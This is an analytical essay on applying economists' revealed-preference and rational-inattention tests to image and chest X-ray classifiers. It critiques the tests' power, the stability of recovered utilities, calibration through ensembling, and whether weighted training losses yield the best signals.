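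The single-utility variant does not allow the networks to have different stakes, but the cost multipliers have the same effect. Suppose a correct label has utility 1 for all three networks, and network *k*'s cost is 1/V_k times its cost in the example. This divides every entry in a row of the table by the same number, so the highest entry stays in the same place. More generally, suitable multipliers always exist if a shared positive utility function satisfies NIAS for all the networks, so NIAC adds no restriction beyond NIAS in the single-utility variant.

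The variant can still fail on NIAS. For example, one network might label 90% of cats and dogs correctly, while another calls 80% of cats "dog" and 80% of dogs "cat". A shared utility function would then satisfy NIAS for both only if it were indifferent between the two labels. But networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs are unlikely to differ in this way.

### With free utilities, almost anything passes

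The main test gives each network its own utility function, and it cannot reject even the network that reverses cats and dogs. Every set of error tables passes unless the data fail to meet the small required margin. The proof uses a scoring rule that meteorologists have long used to grade forecasters.

A forecaster announces a probability *q* for each possible outcome. When outcome *y* occurs, the quadratic score pays

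2q(y) − Σ_z q(z)².

If the true probabilities are γ, the forecaster's expected score is highest for announcing γ, and it then equals Σ_z γ(z)².

We can treat each of a network's labels as an announcement of that label's revealed posterior, and the score as the network's utility. Among images given the same label, the true classes occur with exactly the announced frequencies. Switching those images to another label would mean announcing different probabilities for them, which cannot raise the expected score, so NIAS holds.

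For the information cost of a network's signal, take the average of Σ_z γ(z)² over its labels. This equals the network's expected score, so its utility net of cost is zero. If the network used another network's signal, it could announce only the posteriors attached to its own labels. Its expected score would be no higher than honest announcements would earn with that signal, and honest announcements would earn exactly what the signal costs. The network would end up with zero or less, so it has no reason to switch. (The utilities can be made to lie between 0 and 1 by adding 1 to each and halving the result, and the costs are then halved too.)

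When the network that reverses cats and dogs labels an image "cat", the animal is a dog 80% of the time and a cat 20% of the time. That label scores 0.92 if the animal is a dog and −0.28 if it is a cat. Under the model, the network is therefore an agent that wants to call dogs cats and is fairly good at it, whereas an engineer would call it broken.

This utility function is the table of errors in another form. Using Shannon's mutual information as the cost would not make the test harder to pass either. If the utility is the logarithm of the revealed posterior, the same reasoning holds as long as no entry in the table is zero. The averaged tables meet that condition because a standard network's confidence scores are always above zero.

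Networks can still fail the test, but only because it requires some slack in the inequalities. A network fails if two of its labels have nearly the same revealed posterior, as they would if it were guessing. A pair of networks fails if they sort the images in nearly the same way, because each would then be almost indifferent between the two signals. Neither failure would show that a network makes poor use of costly information.

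The test is strict when the analyst knows the stakes, as in the ball-counting experiment, where the experimenters set the prizes. Caplin and colleagues therefore state NIAS as a condition on a given utility function.

### How economists measure the power of a test

Economists have long worried about tests that are too easy to pass. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) proposed applying revealed-preference tests to simulated shoppers who choose at random. If most of the random shoppers pass, a pass by real shoppers is weak evidence that they are maximising anything. *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* (Beatty and Crawford, 2011) measured a theory's success as the share of real people who pass minus the share of all possible choices that would pass. The score is close to 1 if nearly all real people pass but few of the possible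 choices would, and zero if every possible choice would pass.

Bronars's method applies directly to classifiers. An analyst could fill a set of 20 ten-by-ten tables with random numbers, scale them so that each true class has the right total, and run the test. The quadratic score would rationalise nearly every such set, so the test has almost no power against random tables. Beatty and Crawford's measure would also be close to zero, even though every real network passed.

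Repeating the test on more networks does not solve this problem. *Interpretable Deep Image Classification using Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Jain), a later version of the study, bases the same claim on about 500 numerical experiments with five designs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), a more recent statement of the method, still lets the solver choose both the utilities and the costs. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) extends the approach to language models.

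One study from the same group does report failures. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, analysed comments on about 140,000 videos. The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after one day. The action was one of six patterns of response, which combined a high or low number of comments with a negative, neutral or positive balance of likes and dislikes. They compared 18 categories of video in pairs, and only 45 of the 153 pairs passed the test.

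The conditions as Hoiles and colleagues state them let each category have any utilities between 0 and 1, and utilities of zero satisfy them for every pair. The 108 failures must therefore come from something else, such as a minimum margin or a solver that missed available solutions, so they don't show that the test as stated can reject. NIAC, the comparison between categories, also seems an unlikely cause given the pattern of results. Ten of the categories pass in all 45 pairs they form with each other, and every pair that includes one of the other eight fails. If NIAC were responsible, one would expect some of those eight to pass with some partners. The problem more likely lies within the eight categories, for example in responses that are almost unrelated to how many views a video had.

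### What a large margin means

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy could reply that their networks passed comfortably. They use the margin to measure robustness, since a large margin means that small errors in the tables would not overturn the result. The YouTube pairs that passed had an average margin of 0.007, and those that failed needed an average relaxation of 0.0012 to pass. The image classifiers' margins of 0.026 to 0.079 are several times larger than either, although the two studies scale the numbers differently.

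A wide margin makes it unlikely that the networks passed because of sampling error. It doesn't show that they are trading accuracy against a cost, because the margin depends on how informative the labels are and how much the networks differ. If a network guesses, every label has the same revealed posterior. One label can't be strictly better than another for one group of images and strictly worse for the other, so the margin is zero. The margin is also zero for two networks with identical tables, because a positive margin would require each signal to cost less than the other. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy note that the margin measures how informative the data are relative to uniform data, in which every label is equally likely whatever the true class.

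A large margin requires little. Suppose two networks sort images into ten equally common classes with accuracies of 50% and 80%, and their errors fall evenly on the other nine classes. Suppose also that a correct label is worth 0.25 to the weaker network and 1 to the stronger one, and that the stronger network's signal costs 0.1875 more.

- Relabelling a group of images would cost the weaker network at least 0.11 per image, because 50% of the group belongs to the named class and only 5.6% to any other. The stronger network would lose more.
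- The weaker network would gain 0.075 in expected utility from the better signal but pay 0.1875 more for it.
- The stronger network would lose 0.3 in expected utility from the worse signal and save only 0.1875.

Every inequality in the example holds by a margin of at least 0.11, on a scale where the largest utility is 1. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's figures come from five networks and use a different scale, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But labels that are often right and a gap in accuracy are enough to produce the example's margin without any optimisation.

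This also affects how to compare margins across designs. Other things being equal, a design has a larger margin if its networks improve a lot between epoch 10 and epoch 200, because the solver then has widely spaced signals to work with. If the networks reach their final accuracy within the first ten epochs, the solver has 20 nearly identical tables. Ranking designs by margin would therefore favour slow learning, which has no clear connection with rationality.

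### Trucks, ships and unstable preferences

Even a test that networks always pass could be useful if the utilities it recovered revealed something about the networks. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy emphasise this benefit, describing the recovered utilities as a preference ordering over the classes. The ordering can express, for example, how much more a network prioritises labelling a cat "cat" than labelling it "dog". Ordinary training does not produce such an ordering explicitly.

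However, the recovered preferences vary greatly, even when the network design, photographs and loss stay the same. For VGG16, the utility for trucks is about 119 times the utility for ships under one learning-rate schedule, 0.84 times under another and 0.08 times under a third.

The schedules might have produced networks with different errors, but the method would give unstable answers even if the errors were the same. The analyst has to pick one solution from the feasible set, and Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy offer two ways to do so. The sparsest solution has the smallest sum of utilities, and the most robust one has the largest margin. Minimising a sum pushes the answer to the edge of the set, often to a corner, and a slight change in the data can make a distant corner the new minimum. The most robust solution lies further inside the set, but it is also just one of many.

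The set is also wider for better classifiers. Suppose that 85% of the images labelled "truck" are trucks and 2% are ships, while 85% of those labelled "ship" are ships and 2% are trucks. If only correct labels have value, relabelling the "truck" images as ships would raise expected utility only if ships were more than 42.5 times as valuable as trucks. The same holds in reverse for the "ship" images, so NIAS allows any ratio of ship value to truck value between about 0.024 and 42.5. If only 0.5% of the images under each label belonged to the other class, the upper limit would be 170. Comparisons with other networks may narrow the range, but when a network rarely confuses two classes, its labels provide little evidence about which class has the higher value in its utility function.

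Publishing the lowest and highest ratios in the feasible set would be more informative, like the range of 2.3 to 19 for network A in the hospital example. If the ranges for VGG16's three schedules overlap, the schedules may not have changed its priorities.

The utilities are also hard to read as preferences. The 20 networks in a test were trained on the same loss for different lengths of time, yet the main model gives each one its own utility function. In the worked example of three networks, the model accounts for the rise in accuracy from 50% to 80% by raising the value of a correct label from 0.5 to 0.8. If those were three stages in the training of one network, the model would imply that the network came to value correct labels more, even though the training loss penalised errors in the same way at every stage.

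In the single-utility variant, the network's utilities stay the same and its information costs fall instead as training continues. This is closer to what the engineers did, since they kept the loss the same and trained the network for longer. But both variants fit the example equally well, because multiplying the network's utilities by V_k has the same effect on its choices as dividing its costs by V_k. We therefore can't tell from the error tables alone whether the utilities rose or the information costs fell.

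### A compact description

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also defend the model as a compact description of the networks. In the earlier version of the paper, they contrast the networks' hundreds of thousands of weights with the model's few hundred parameters. This compactness helps someone who wants a summary of behaviour and doesn't need the weights.

But the error tables describe the networks' behaviour more compactly than the model fitted to them. A ten-by-ten table contains 90 independent numbers, since the entries for each true class must add up to 1, so five tables contain 450. The model that rationalises them has, for each network, 100 utilities and one cost, which makes 505 unknowns. For 20 networks, the tables contain 1,800 independent numbers and the model has 2,020 unknowns.

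The single-utility variant is much smaller, with 100 utilities, 20 costs and 20 multipliers, or 140 numbers for 20 networks. But these numbers do not reproduce the tables. If unused signals have the lowest costs that fit the data, as in Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's construction, a shared utility function makes each one's cost depend only on the expected utility it provides. If that utility function is accuracy, the model can account for how often each network is right but not for which errors it makes. It assigns the same cost to a network that mistakes cats for dogs and to one that mistakes cats for trucks, provided that both are right equally often.

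The larger model has a similar gap. When the margin is positive, the lowest-cost construction gives each network's own signal and all sufficiently similar ones the same expected utility minus cost, because any change in expected utility is matched by an equal change in cost. The observed table is optimal, but so are countless slightly different tables, and the model doesn't explain why the network produced that one. A different cost function, such as the average squared posterior in the quadratic-score example, can remove most of these ties, but then the utilities must already contain the revealed posteriors.

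### Forecasts at new noise levels

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's best reply is that their model can predict new results, since a model merely adjusted to fit old data may still go wrong on new data. They trained networks at several levels of image noise, fitted their model, and used it to predict the accuracy for each class at noise levels it had not seen. The largest error was 5.9 percentage points. An engineer who trusted these predictions could estimate a network's performance without training it again.

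The new noise levels lay midway between levels at which the networks had been trained, which makes the task fairly easy. A simple alternative is to average the accuracies at the two neighbouring levels. The paper reports neither this baseline nor any other.

The alternative, a straight-line forecast between neighbouring noise levels, would be hard to beat if those levels were close together. Suppose accuracy on ships is 80% at one level and 70% at the next. If accuracy keeps falling as noise increases, its value at the midpoint lies between those two figures, so a forecast of 75% is wrong by at most 5 points. In general, the midpoint forecast is wrong by at most half the difference between the neighbouring accuracies. Wherever that difference was less than 11.8 points, the forecast's error would be below 5.9 points, which is the model's largest error. It could be far smaller, because a smooth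 curve is nearly straight over a short distance.

The YouTube study has a similar result. Hoiles and colleagues report that their recovered utilities predict commenting behaviour with 83% accuracy. How good that is depends on how accurate it would be to always predict the most common response to videos with the same number of views.

Forecasts could still provide evidence for the economic model if they beat a simple curve fitted to the accuracies. Forecasting at noise levels well outside the training range would be a harder test, because curves that agree between known points can diverge beyond them. Predicting the effect of a change in the loss would be harder still, since a curve fitted to past accuracies contains no information about how a network will respond to new penalties.

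## What happens when the objective is known and varied?

The test is much harder to pass when the analyst cannot choose the utilities. Caplin and colleagues trained a chest X-ray network under three losses and used the negative of each loss as the modelled agent's utility function, leaving only the information cost unspecified. Fixing the utilities rules out the quadratic-score construction, which can rationalise nearly any table of errors because the analyst chooses utilities to fit it.

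Caplin and colleagues trained a 121-layer version of CheXNeXt, a network other researchers had built to detect fourteen chest diseases, to detect only pneumonia. They used ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays with computer-generated disease labels. About 1,400 of the X-rays (1.27%) are labelled "pneumonia". Caplin and colleagues treated the labels as correct, so a posterior here is the probability that an image has the label, which may differ from the probability that the patient has the disease.

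Every network minimised a weighted log loss. For a score *a* between 0 and 1, the loss is

−*b* log *a* if the image has the label "pneumonia", and −(1 − *b*) log(1 − *a*) if it does not.

The class weight *b* was 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99, so pneumonia images counted about 2.3, 9 or 99 times as heavily as the others. The rest of the training procedure stayed the same. Each run took about 90 minutes, and the 400 runs for each weight took about 1,800 hours in total across the three weights. (The appendix gives 480 runs.) Caplin and colleagues rotated which images were used for training and which for testing. Each image's final score is an average over the networks that had not trained on it, 96 of them according to the appendix.

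### Why a 1% risk can earn a score of 0.5

Suppose the agent's posterior probability of pneumonia is *g*. The expected loss from a score of *a* is

−*bg* log *a* − (1 − *b*)(1 − *g*) log(1 − *a*).

This is lowest where its slope is zero, which means that *bg*/*a* = (1 − *b*)(1 − *g*)/(1 − *a*). Solving for *a* gives the optimal score:

*a* = *bg* / (*bg* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *g*)).

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because the odds of the optimal score equal the posterior odds multiplied by *b*/(1 − *b*). When the weight *b* is 0.99, the multiplier is 99. A 1% risk has odds of 1 to 99, so its optimal score has odds of 1 to 1, or a value of 0.5. The table gives the optimal scores for other risks and weights.

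| Posterior probability of pneumonia | *b* = 0.5 (equal weights) | *b* = 0.7 | *b* = 0.9 | *b* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 1.27% (the prior) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

At a weight of 0.99, a network that had learned nothing about X-rays should give every patient a score of 0.56. A doctor who read this score as a 56% chance of pneumonia would overestimate the risk by a factor of 44.

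*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to any number of classes. The optimal score for each class is its posterior probability multiplied by its weight, divided by the sum of these products over all classes. An analyst can recover the probabilities by dividing each score by its class weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the network responds optimally to the class weights, the recovered probabilities will match the observed frequencies.

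### Did the scores match the formula?

NIAS is stricter for scores than for labels. In the hospital example, the label "pneumonia" was optimal for any risk above 10%. But each risk has only one optimal score, so exactly 1% of the images that score 0.5 at a weight of 0.99 must be pneumonia cases. If the share were 2%, raising all those scores to 0.67 would lower the loss, so the network would fail NIAS.

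No finite set of images will match the formula exactly, so Caplin and colleagues sorted the images by score into ten groups of equal size and plotted each group's average score against its share of pneumonia cases. For all three weights, the points lie close to the curve that the formula predicts. Scores from training with equal weights are close to the observed frequencies without any conversion. Caplin and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is very close to loss calibrated.

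This pass is stronger evidence than the passes on CIFAR-10, because the formula has no adjustable parameters. It predicts that changing the weight from 0.5 to 0.99 will raise the score for a 1% risk from 0.01 to 0.5, and the averaged scores shifted much as predicted. Training that succeeds in minimising the loss should also produce this shift.

However, the evidence is a graph, with no formal test of the fit. Each of the ten groups contains about 11,200 images, and the top group probably covers a wide range of scores. If the scores in that group were too high for some images and too low for others, the errors could cancel in the average.

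### Ninety-six networks as one agent

Single networks often fail this test. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in *On calibration of modern neural networks* (2017) that deep image classifiers tend to be overconfident, and that larger models are worse. An overconfident network might give each image in a group a score of 0.9 when only 70% of them belong to the class. Lowering all those scores to 0.7 would reduce an unweighted log loss, so the network fails NIAS. It then fits neither capacity-constrained nor costly learning, since both require optimal use of the signal.

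In the 2022 version of their paper, Caplin and colleagues connect overconfidence with overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training images. CheXNeXt has almost seven million adjustable parameters, and each run used about 78,000 training images. Caplin and colleagues stopped training early to limit overfitting, and they say averaging the networks' scores probably also explains why the scores were loss calibrated.

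Suppose that no network can distinguish among 100 particular images, half of which show pneumonia. Each overfitted network scores 50 of them at 0.9 and the rest at 0.1, regardless of which ones show pneumonia, and the 50 images differ from network to network. Each network is badly overconfident, because only half of the images it scores at 0.9 show pneumonia, and its average log loss is 1.20. If we average the scores of 96 such networks, nearly every image gets a score close to 0.5, which is the correct probability. The average is therefore calibrated, and the loss falls to about 0.70.

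If the average is calibrated, the individual networks cannot all be calibrated unless their scores are identical. Let *Y* be 1 for a pneumonia image and 0 for any other. When a network's scores *s* are calibrated, the mean of *sY* over all images equals the mean of *s*², because a share *s* of the images with score *s* have *Y* = 1. If every network is calibrated and their average score *S* is too, the mean of *S*² must equal the average of the networks' means of *s*², because the mean of *SY* is the average of the networks' means of *sY*. But the square of an average is less than the average of the squares unless all the numbers are the same, so the networks would have to give the same score as one another on each image.

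The same proof works for the weighted losses, because loss calibration at weight *b* is ordinary calibration in a sample where each pneumonia image has weight *b* and each other image has weight 1 − *b*. Separate training runs give different scores, so if the averaged scores are exactly loss calibrated, some individual networks fail NIAS. The failures may be small if the networks mostly agree.

The agent that passed the test is therefore a group of networks. A hospital that installed only one of them might get a network that does not use its signal optimally. An engineer could correct this by recalibrating the network's scores, but then the engineer would be partly responsible for the optimal use of the signal.

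Averaging the networks' outputs keeps random variation between training runs from hiding the very small differences between losses. Computing each network's loss separately and then averaging the losses would also reduce this noise, but it would preserve any overconfidence and describe a typical network rather than an ensemble.

Newer designs may be well calibrated without a committee of networks. In *Revisiting the calibration of modern neural networks* (2021), Matthias Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that the most accurate recent ones were well calibrated. Unlike CheXNeXt, these were not convolutional networks, and they also stayed better calibrated on images that differed from their training data. Larger or more accurate networks are therefore not inevitably overconfident.

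That study did not examine heavily weighted losses, which can cause trouble even for newer designs such as vision transformers. Autor and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with cats weighted 99 times as heavily as other classes. They compared them with transformers trained on equal weights, whose scores they converted afterwards using the formula. They evaluated each network separately, without averaging scores. The weighted loss was 0.033 with weighted training and 0.024 with conversion, but the value of the resulting labels was almost identical, at 0.988 and 0.989, so the difference was mainly in the scores behind the labels. Overconfidence could explain part of this difference, since log loss penalises confident errors severely, but a poorer signal could also explain it.

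### The best signal came from the lowest weight

To test capacity-constrained learning, Caplin and colleagues needed to know how well each network's signal would perform under the other loss functions. They used the formula to recover posteriors from the averaged scores, then converted these into the optimal scores for each loss function. The table gives the resulting losses in hundredths. The last column, calculated from the prior of 1.27%, shows the loss from giving every image the same optimal score.

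| | Signal from training at 0.7 | Signal from training at 0.9 | Signal from training at 0.99 | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with *b* = 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 | 4.02 |
| Loss with *b* = 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 | 3.67 |
| Loss with *b* = 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 | 1.54 |

Under capacity-constrained learning, each loss should be lowest with the signal from training on that loss. This is true only in the first row, because the signal from training at 0.7 gives the lowest loss in every row. To estimate the uncertainty in these figures, Caplin and colleagues randomly redrew the images with replacement 10,000 times (bootstrapping). They rejected capacity-constrained learning with p = 0.001, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

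The result contradicts the usual assumption that training on a loss produces the best signal for that loss. The same design and images could produce a better signal for the 0.99 loss than training on that loss did.

However, the shortfall is small. Using the signal from training at 0.7 would lower the 0.99 loss by about 0.4% and the 0.9 loss by less than 0.1%. Training at 0.99 lowered the loss by about 0.17 hundredths compared with having no signal, and the further reduction it missed was 0.005 hundredths, or 3% of that amount. Capacity-constrained learning is therefore false for these networks, but it is a good approximation.

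People also fail this test in most of the visual tasks that Caplin and colleagues examined in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*. When participants had to identify the most common shape on a screen, for example, they failed at all four levels of difficulty. But relative to the rewards available, the violations in the ball-counting experiment were larger than those of the X-ray networks, so a fixed capacity describes the networks better than it describes the ball-counting participants.

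Autor and colleagues found a larger gap when they trained networks to detect several chest diseases at once, with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1. Over five runs, weighted training gave an average weighted loss of 0.805, compared with 0.749 for equal-weight training followed by conversion. Every converted run beat every weighted run, so the earlier rejection is unlikely to have been due to chance in one set of data splits. The 7% gap includes both any deterioration in the signal and any failure of the weighted networks to use their signals well, because it compares their raw scores with converted scores.

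### A pass by two ten-millionths

Costly learning could still explain why training at 0.9 and 0.99 did not produce the better signal, if that signal's information cost was high enough. Caplin and colleagues did not reject costly learning because they found that the data satisfy NIAC. But the comparison between the 0.7 and 0.9 networks is extremely close.

Their more precise figures are in units of 0.00001. Using the 0.9 network's signal would raise the 0.7 loss by 2.548 units, while using the 0.7 network's signal would lower the 0.9 loss by 2.529 units. Swapping signals would therefore raise their combined loss by 0.019 units, or 0.00000019. The combined loss is about 0.071, so the pair passes by less than three parts in a million.

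The information cost of the 0.7 network's signal must exceed that of the 0.9 network's signal by between 2.529 and 2.548 units. If the difference were smaller, training at 0.9 should have produced the 0.7 network's signal, and if it were larger, training at 0.7 should have produced the 0.9 network's signal. Caplin and colleagues note in their 2024 working paper that the data nearly determine the relationship between these two costs. The comparison with the 0.99 network is looser, since the 0.9 network's signal can cost anywhere from 4.463 to 9.938 units more than the 0.99 network's.

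Only 53% of the bootstrap samples satisfy NIAC. If the close pair causes nearly all the failures and the bootstrap results follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the margin is about 13 times the margin. The data are therefore compatible with NIAC being narrowly violated as well as narrowly satisfied. Costly learning is not rejected because it is the null hypothesis, and rejecting it would take strong evidence. If the null hypothesis were that costly learning is false, these data would not reject that either.

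The bootstrap also leaves out some uncertainty, because it resamples images but not training runs, and the loss table assumes that the scores are exactly loss calibrated. If the posteriors recovered from the 0.7 network were 5% too high, a true risk of 1.27% would appear as 1.33%. For images at that average risk, the error would change the combined loss after a swap, relative to the loss before it, by about 0.2 units, which is ten times the margin. An error of 5% could easily go unnoticed on a graph with logarithmic axes.

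Caplin and colleagues defend the power of their test by pointing out that the other five possible orderings of the three signals among the losses would all have failed. But this follows from passing NIAC by any margin. A strict pass means that the observed ordering gives a lower total loss than the other five, and each of those fails because the networks could reduce the total by returning to the observed ordering. The claim therefore adds nothing to the pass itself, and it holds in the full sample only because of the same margin of 0.019 units.

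If the three signals had been assigned to the three losses at random, the probability of passing would have been one in six, so this test improves on the CIFAR-10 test. The experiment could also have produced a clear failure. For instance, if the 0.99 network had learned the best signal and the 0.7 network the worst, swapping their signals would have lowered the combined loss by at least 5.4 units.

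A strong rival explanation, though, is that heavy weights impair training for reasons unrelated to any trade-off. Signal quality would then fall steadily as the weight rises, as it did here. Such networks would still pass the test as long as their signals are better where a better signal reduces the loss more. A better signal clearly reduces the loss more at a weight of 0.7 than at 0.99, but the reductions at 0.7 and 0.9 are nearly equal.

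### Stakes without a natural unit

Caplin and colleagues attribute the ordering of the signals to differences in what was at stake. The two weights, *b* and 1 − *b*, add up to 1, so raising the weight on pneumonia lowers the weight on the 98.7% of images without it. The average weight per image is about 0.31 when *b* is 0.7, 0.11 when it is 0.9 and 0.02 when it is 0.99. On this account, the 0.7 network acts as if it had the most to gain from learning, enough to justify the highest information cost.

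Multiplying every payoff by ten makes attention more worthwhile for a person, but multiplying a network's loss by ten may have almost no effect. Caplin and colleagues used Adam, a training method that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients (the slopes of the loss that guide training), which largely cancels any constant factor in the loss. Autor and colleagues also say that engineers would in practice offset a uniform rescaling by changing the learning rate.

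NIAC, on the other hand, is sensitive to such factors because it adds up losses from different networks. Multiplying the 0.9 loss by 1.01 changes only its units, not the scores or the images, but it raises the saving from 2.529 to 2.554. This is more than the 2.548 that the 0.7 network would lose, so the pair fails.

Other conventions for setting the units are just as reasonable. Autor and colleagues scale their losses so that scoring every image with the prior gives the same expected loss under every set of weights. Doing the same here lowers the 0.9 loss by about 17% relative to the 0.7 loss, and the pair passes NIAC by about 0.44 units instead of 0.019. Another convention holds fixed the loss from the best score a network with no signal could give (the last column of the table above). This raises the 0.9 loss by about 9% relative to the 0.7 loss, and the pair fails. A cycle through all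 three networks also fails, although the published figures do not show whether either failure would be statistically significant.

The difficulty extends beyond this close pair. Suppose that multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change the network that training produces, and that network *m*'s loss would be lower with network *n*'s signal than with its own. We can then multiply network *m*'s loss by a constant large enough that the reduction from swapping signals exceeds any increase in network *n*'s loss. Both networks would be unchanged, but they would now fail NIAC. For such a training method, any violation of capacity-constrained learning becomes a violation of costly learning once the test includes rescaled losses.

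Caplin and colleagues do not report training on rescaled losses, and scale might affect training through details such as the early-stopping rule. Multiplying the 0.9 loss by ten and training again would test this. If the new networks learned a better signal, raising the stakes would affect them much as it affects people. If they learned the same signal, the ten-times loss would fail NIAC against the 0.7 loss, and the pass in the original experiment would depend on how the losses happened to be scaled.

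## Does the economic reading say how to train a classifier?

If training on a loss doesn't always produce the best signal for that loss, an engineer might do better by training on a different one. A hospital might regard a missed case of pneumonia as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An engineer who therefore weights pneumonia at 99 to 1 in training assumes that the network will learn what matters to the hospital. Autor and colleagues call this assumption the aligned learning premise, and in their experiments it was false. Networks trained with equal weights, once their outputs were converted with the optimal-score formula, had a lower weighted loss than networks trained on the weighted loss itself.

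### Six comparisons

The X-ray experiment used the 91,324 images in ChestX-ray14 that have a single label, counting "no finding" as a label. The network had to choose among all the labels, whereas the earlier X-ray network only detected pneumonia. Autor and colleagues trained each version five times, for 40 epochs. For photographs, they took vision transformers that other researchers had trained on a much larger collection and trained them further on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In each comparison, one class had 99 times the weight of every other class. The table gives the average weighted loss on test images.

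| Class with the heavy weight | Share of images | Weighted training | Equal weights, then conversion | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration (a shadow in the lung) | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
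| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 1% | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

In every row except infiltration, the worst converted run beat the best weighted run. Each figure comes from the epoch or step with the lowest test loss, which makes both methods look better than they would in practice, where an engineer has to decide when to stop training without seeing the test images. Selecting the epoch this way doesn't explain the pneumonia result, because conversion was ahead after every epoch.

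The gains were smaller for the labels themselves, because many changes in a score leave the label unchanged. Autor and colleagues found that the value of the labels to a user with 99-to-1 priorities rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and from 0.355 to 0.363 for pneumothorax, but did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration. The pneumonia figure is noisy, since the test set contains only about 55 pneumonia images.

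### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks that a loss rewards: choosing the best score for a given posterior, and learning, which means getting more informative posteriors. The weighted loss rewards the right choices. However, at 99 to 1 the optimal score is above 0.9 for any risk over about 10%, so it barely changes between a risk of 40% and one of 60%. Learning which of those two risks is correct therefore lowers the loss very little.

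The curvature of the lowest attainable expected loss measures how little. Let *g* be the posterior probability of pneumonia, *b* the weight on pneumonia images and 1 − *b* the weight on the others. Write L(*g*) for the expected loss from the optimal score *a*. Autor and colleagues prove that the slope of L is

−*b* log *a* + (1 − *b*) log(1 − *a*).

The score *a* also moves when *g* does, but this has no first-order effect on the loss because *a* is already optimal. Substituting the formula for *a* and differentiating once more shows that L bends downwards, with a curvature of size

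*b*(1 − *b*) / [*g*(1 − *g*)(*bg* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *g*))].

If new evidence splits a group of images with risk *g* into equal halves with risks *g* − *e* and *g* + *e*, the expected loss falls by about half the curvature times *e*². For example, splitting a group with 50% risk into halves with 40% and 60% risk lowers the expected loss by 0.010 with equal weights, but by only 0.0004 when *b* is 0.99.

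| Posterior probability *g* | Curvature at *b* = 0.5 | Curvature at *b* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 501 | 902 |
| 0.3% | 167 | 256 |
| 1% | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.08 |

The two curvatures are equal at *g* = 1 − *b* for any *b*. This is also the risk at which a hospital with these priorities switches from "clear" to "pneumonia". Compared with the unweighted loss, the weighted loss therefore gives a smaller reward for learning above the hospital's threshold and a larger one below it.

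For a rare disease, most images are below the threshold. If 0.3% of images show pneumonia, a network that has learned nothing gives every image a risk of 0.3%. The weighted loss rewards the first small improvements on that estimate about 1.5 times as much as the equal-weight loss does. It rewards perfect knowledge about 32% less, because identifying the sick patients means raising their estimated risk through the range in which the weighted loss is nearly flat. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted loss rewards learning more at extreme probabilities, and suggest that weighted training might therefore suit tasks where the initial learning is very easy, but when a disease is rare, the images start at an extreme probability before any learning.

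### The scale of the weights

These comparisons depend on the two weights adding up to 1. Multiplying both weights by the same number leaves the optimal scores unchanged but multiplies the curvature by that number. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the curvature for weights of any size and shows that if either weight exceeds 1, the weighted loss rewards learning more than the ordinary log loss does for at least some posteriors.

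The table shows this result for several scales, all with a ratio of 99 to 1. The ordinary loss gives every image a weight of 1.

| Weight on the chosen class | Weight on other images | Where the weighted loss rewards learning more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | Nowhere |
| 1.98 | 0.02 | Risks below 1% |
| 9.17 | 0.093 | Risks below 8.3% |
| 99 | 1 | All risks |

The second row is equivalent to comparing *b* = 0.99 with *b* = 0.5. The third is the scale that Autor and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, with the ten weights averaging 1. For X-rays, their rule of keeping the prior's expected loss constant, combined with their published class frequencies, implies weights of more than 20 for pneumonia images and more than 0.2 for other images. On that scale, the weighted loss rewards learning about pneumonia more at every risk up to at least 20%, a range that must include nearly all the images. The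 damping in the theory is therefore largely absent from the leading experiment.

Autor and colleagues would reply that rescaling a loss has little practical effect. They say their analysis illustrates distortions in the loss surface that training descends. But this reply is hard to reconcile with costly learning, in which large enough stakes would make a better signal worth its information cost. If no increase in the loss's scale can restore learning, a fixed information cost does not describe the training. Capacity-constrained learning can't explain the result either.

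### From one hospital to every user

Gans asks when equal-weight training is better for every possible user, not just for one with known priorities. In his model, a version of costly learning, training picks a distribution of posteriors. If weighting makes L less curved at every posterior, the weighted posteriors cannot be more spread out than the equal-weight ones. The argument compares the two training outcomes, which cancels the learning costs, as in the proof of NIAC. Gans also assumes that one of the two distributions is always a more spread-out version of the other, so the weighted posteriors must be bunched closer to the prior.

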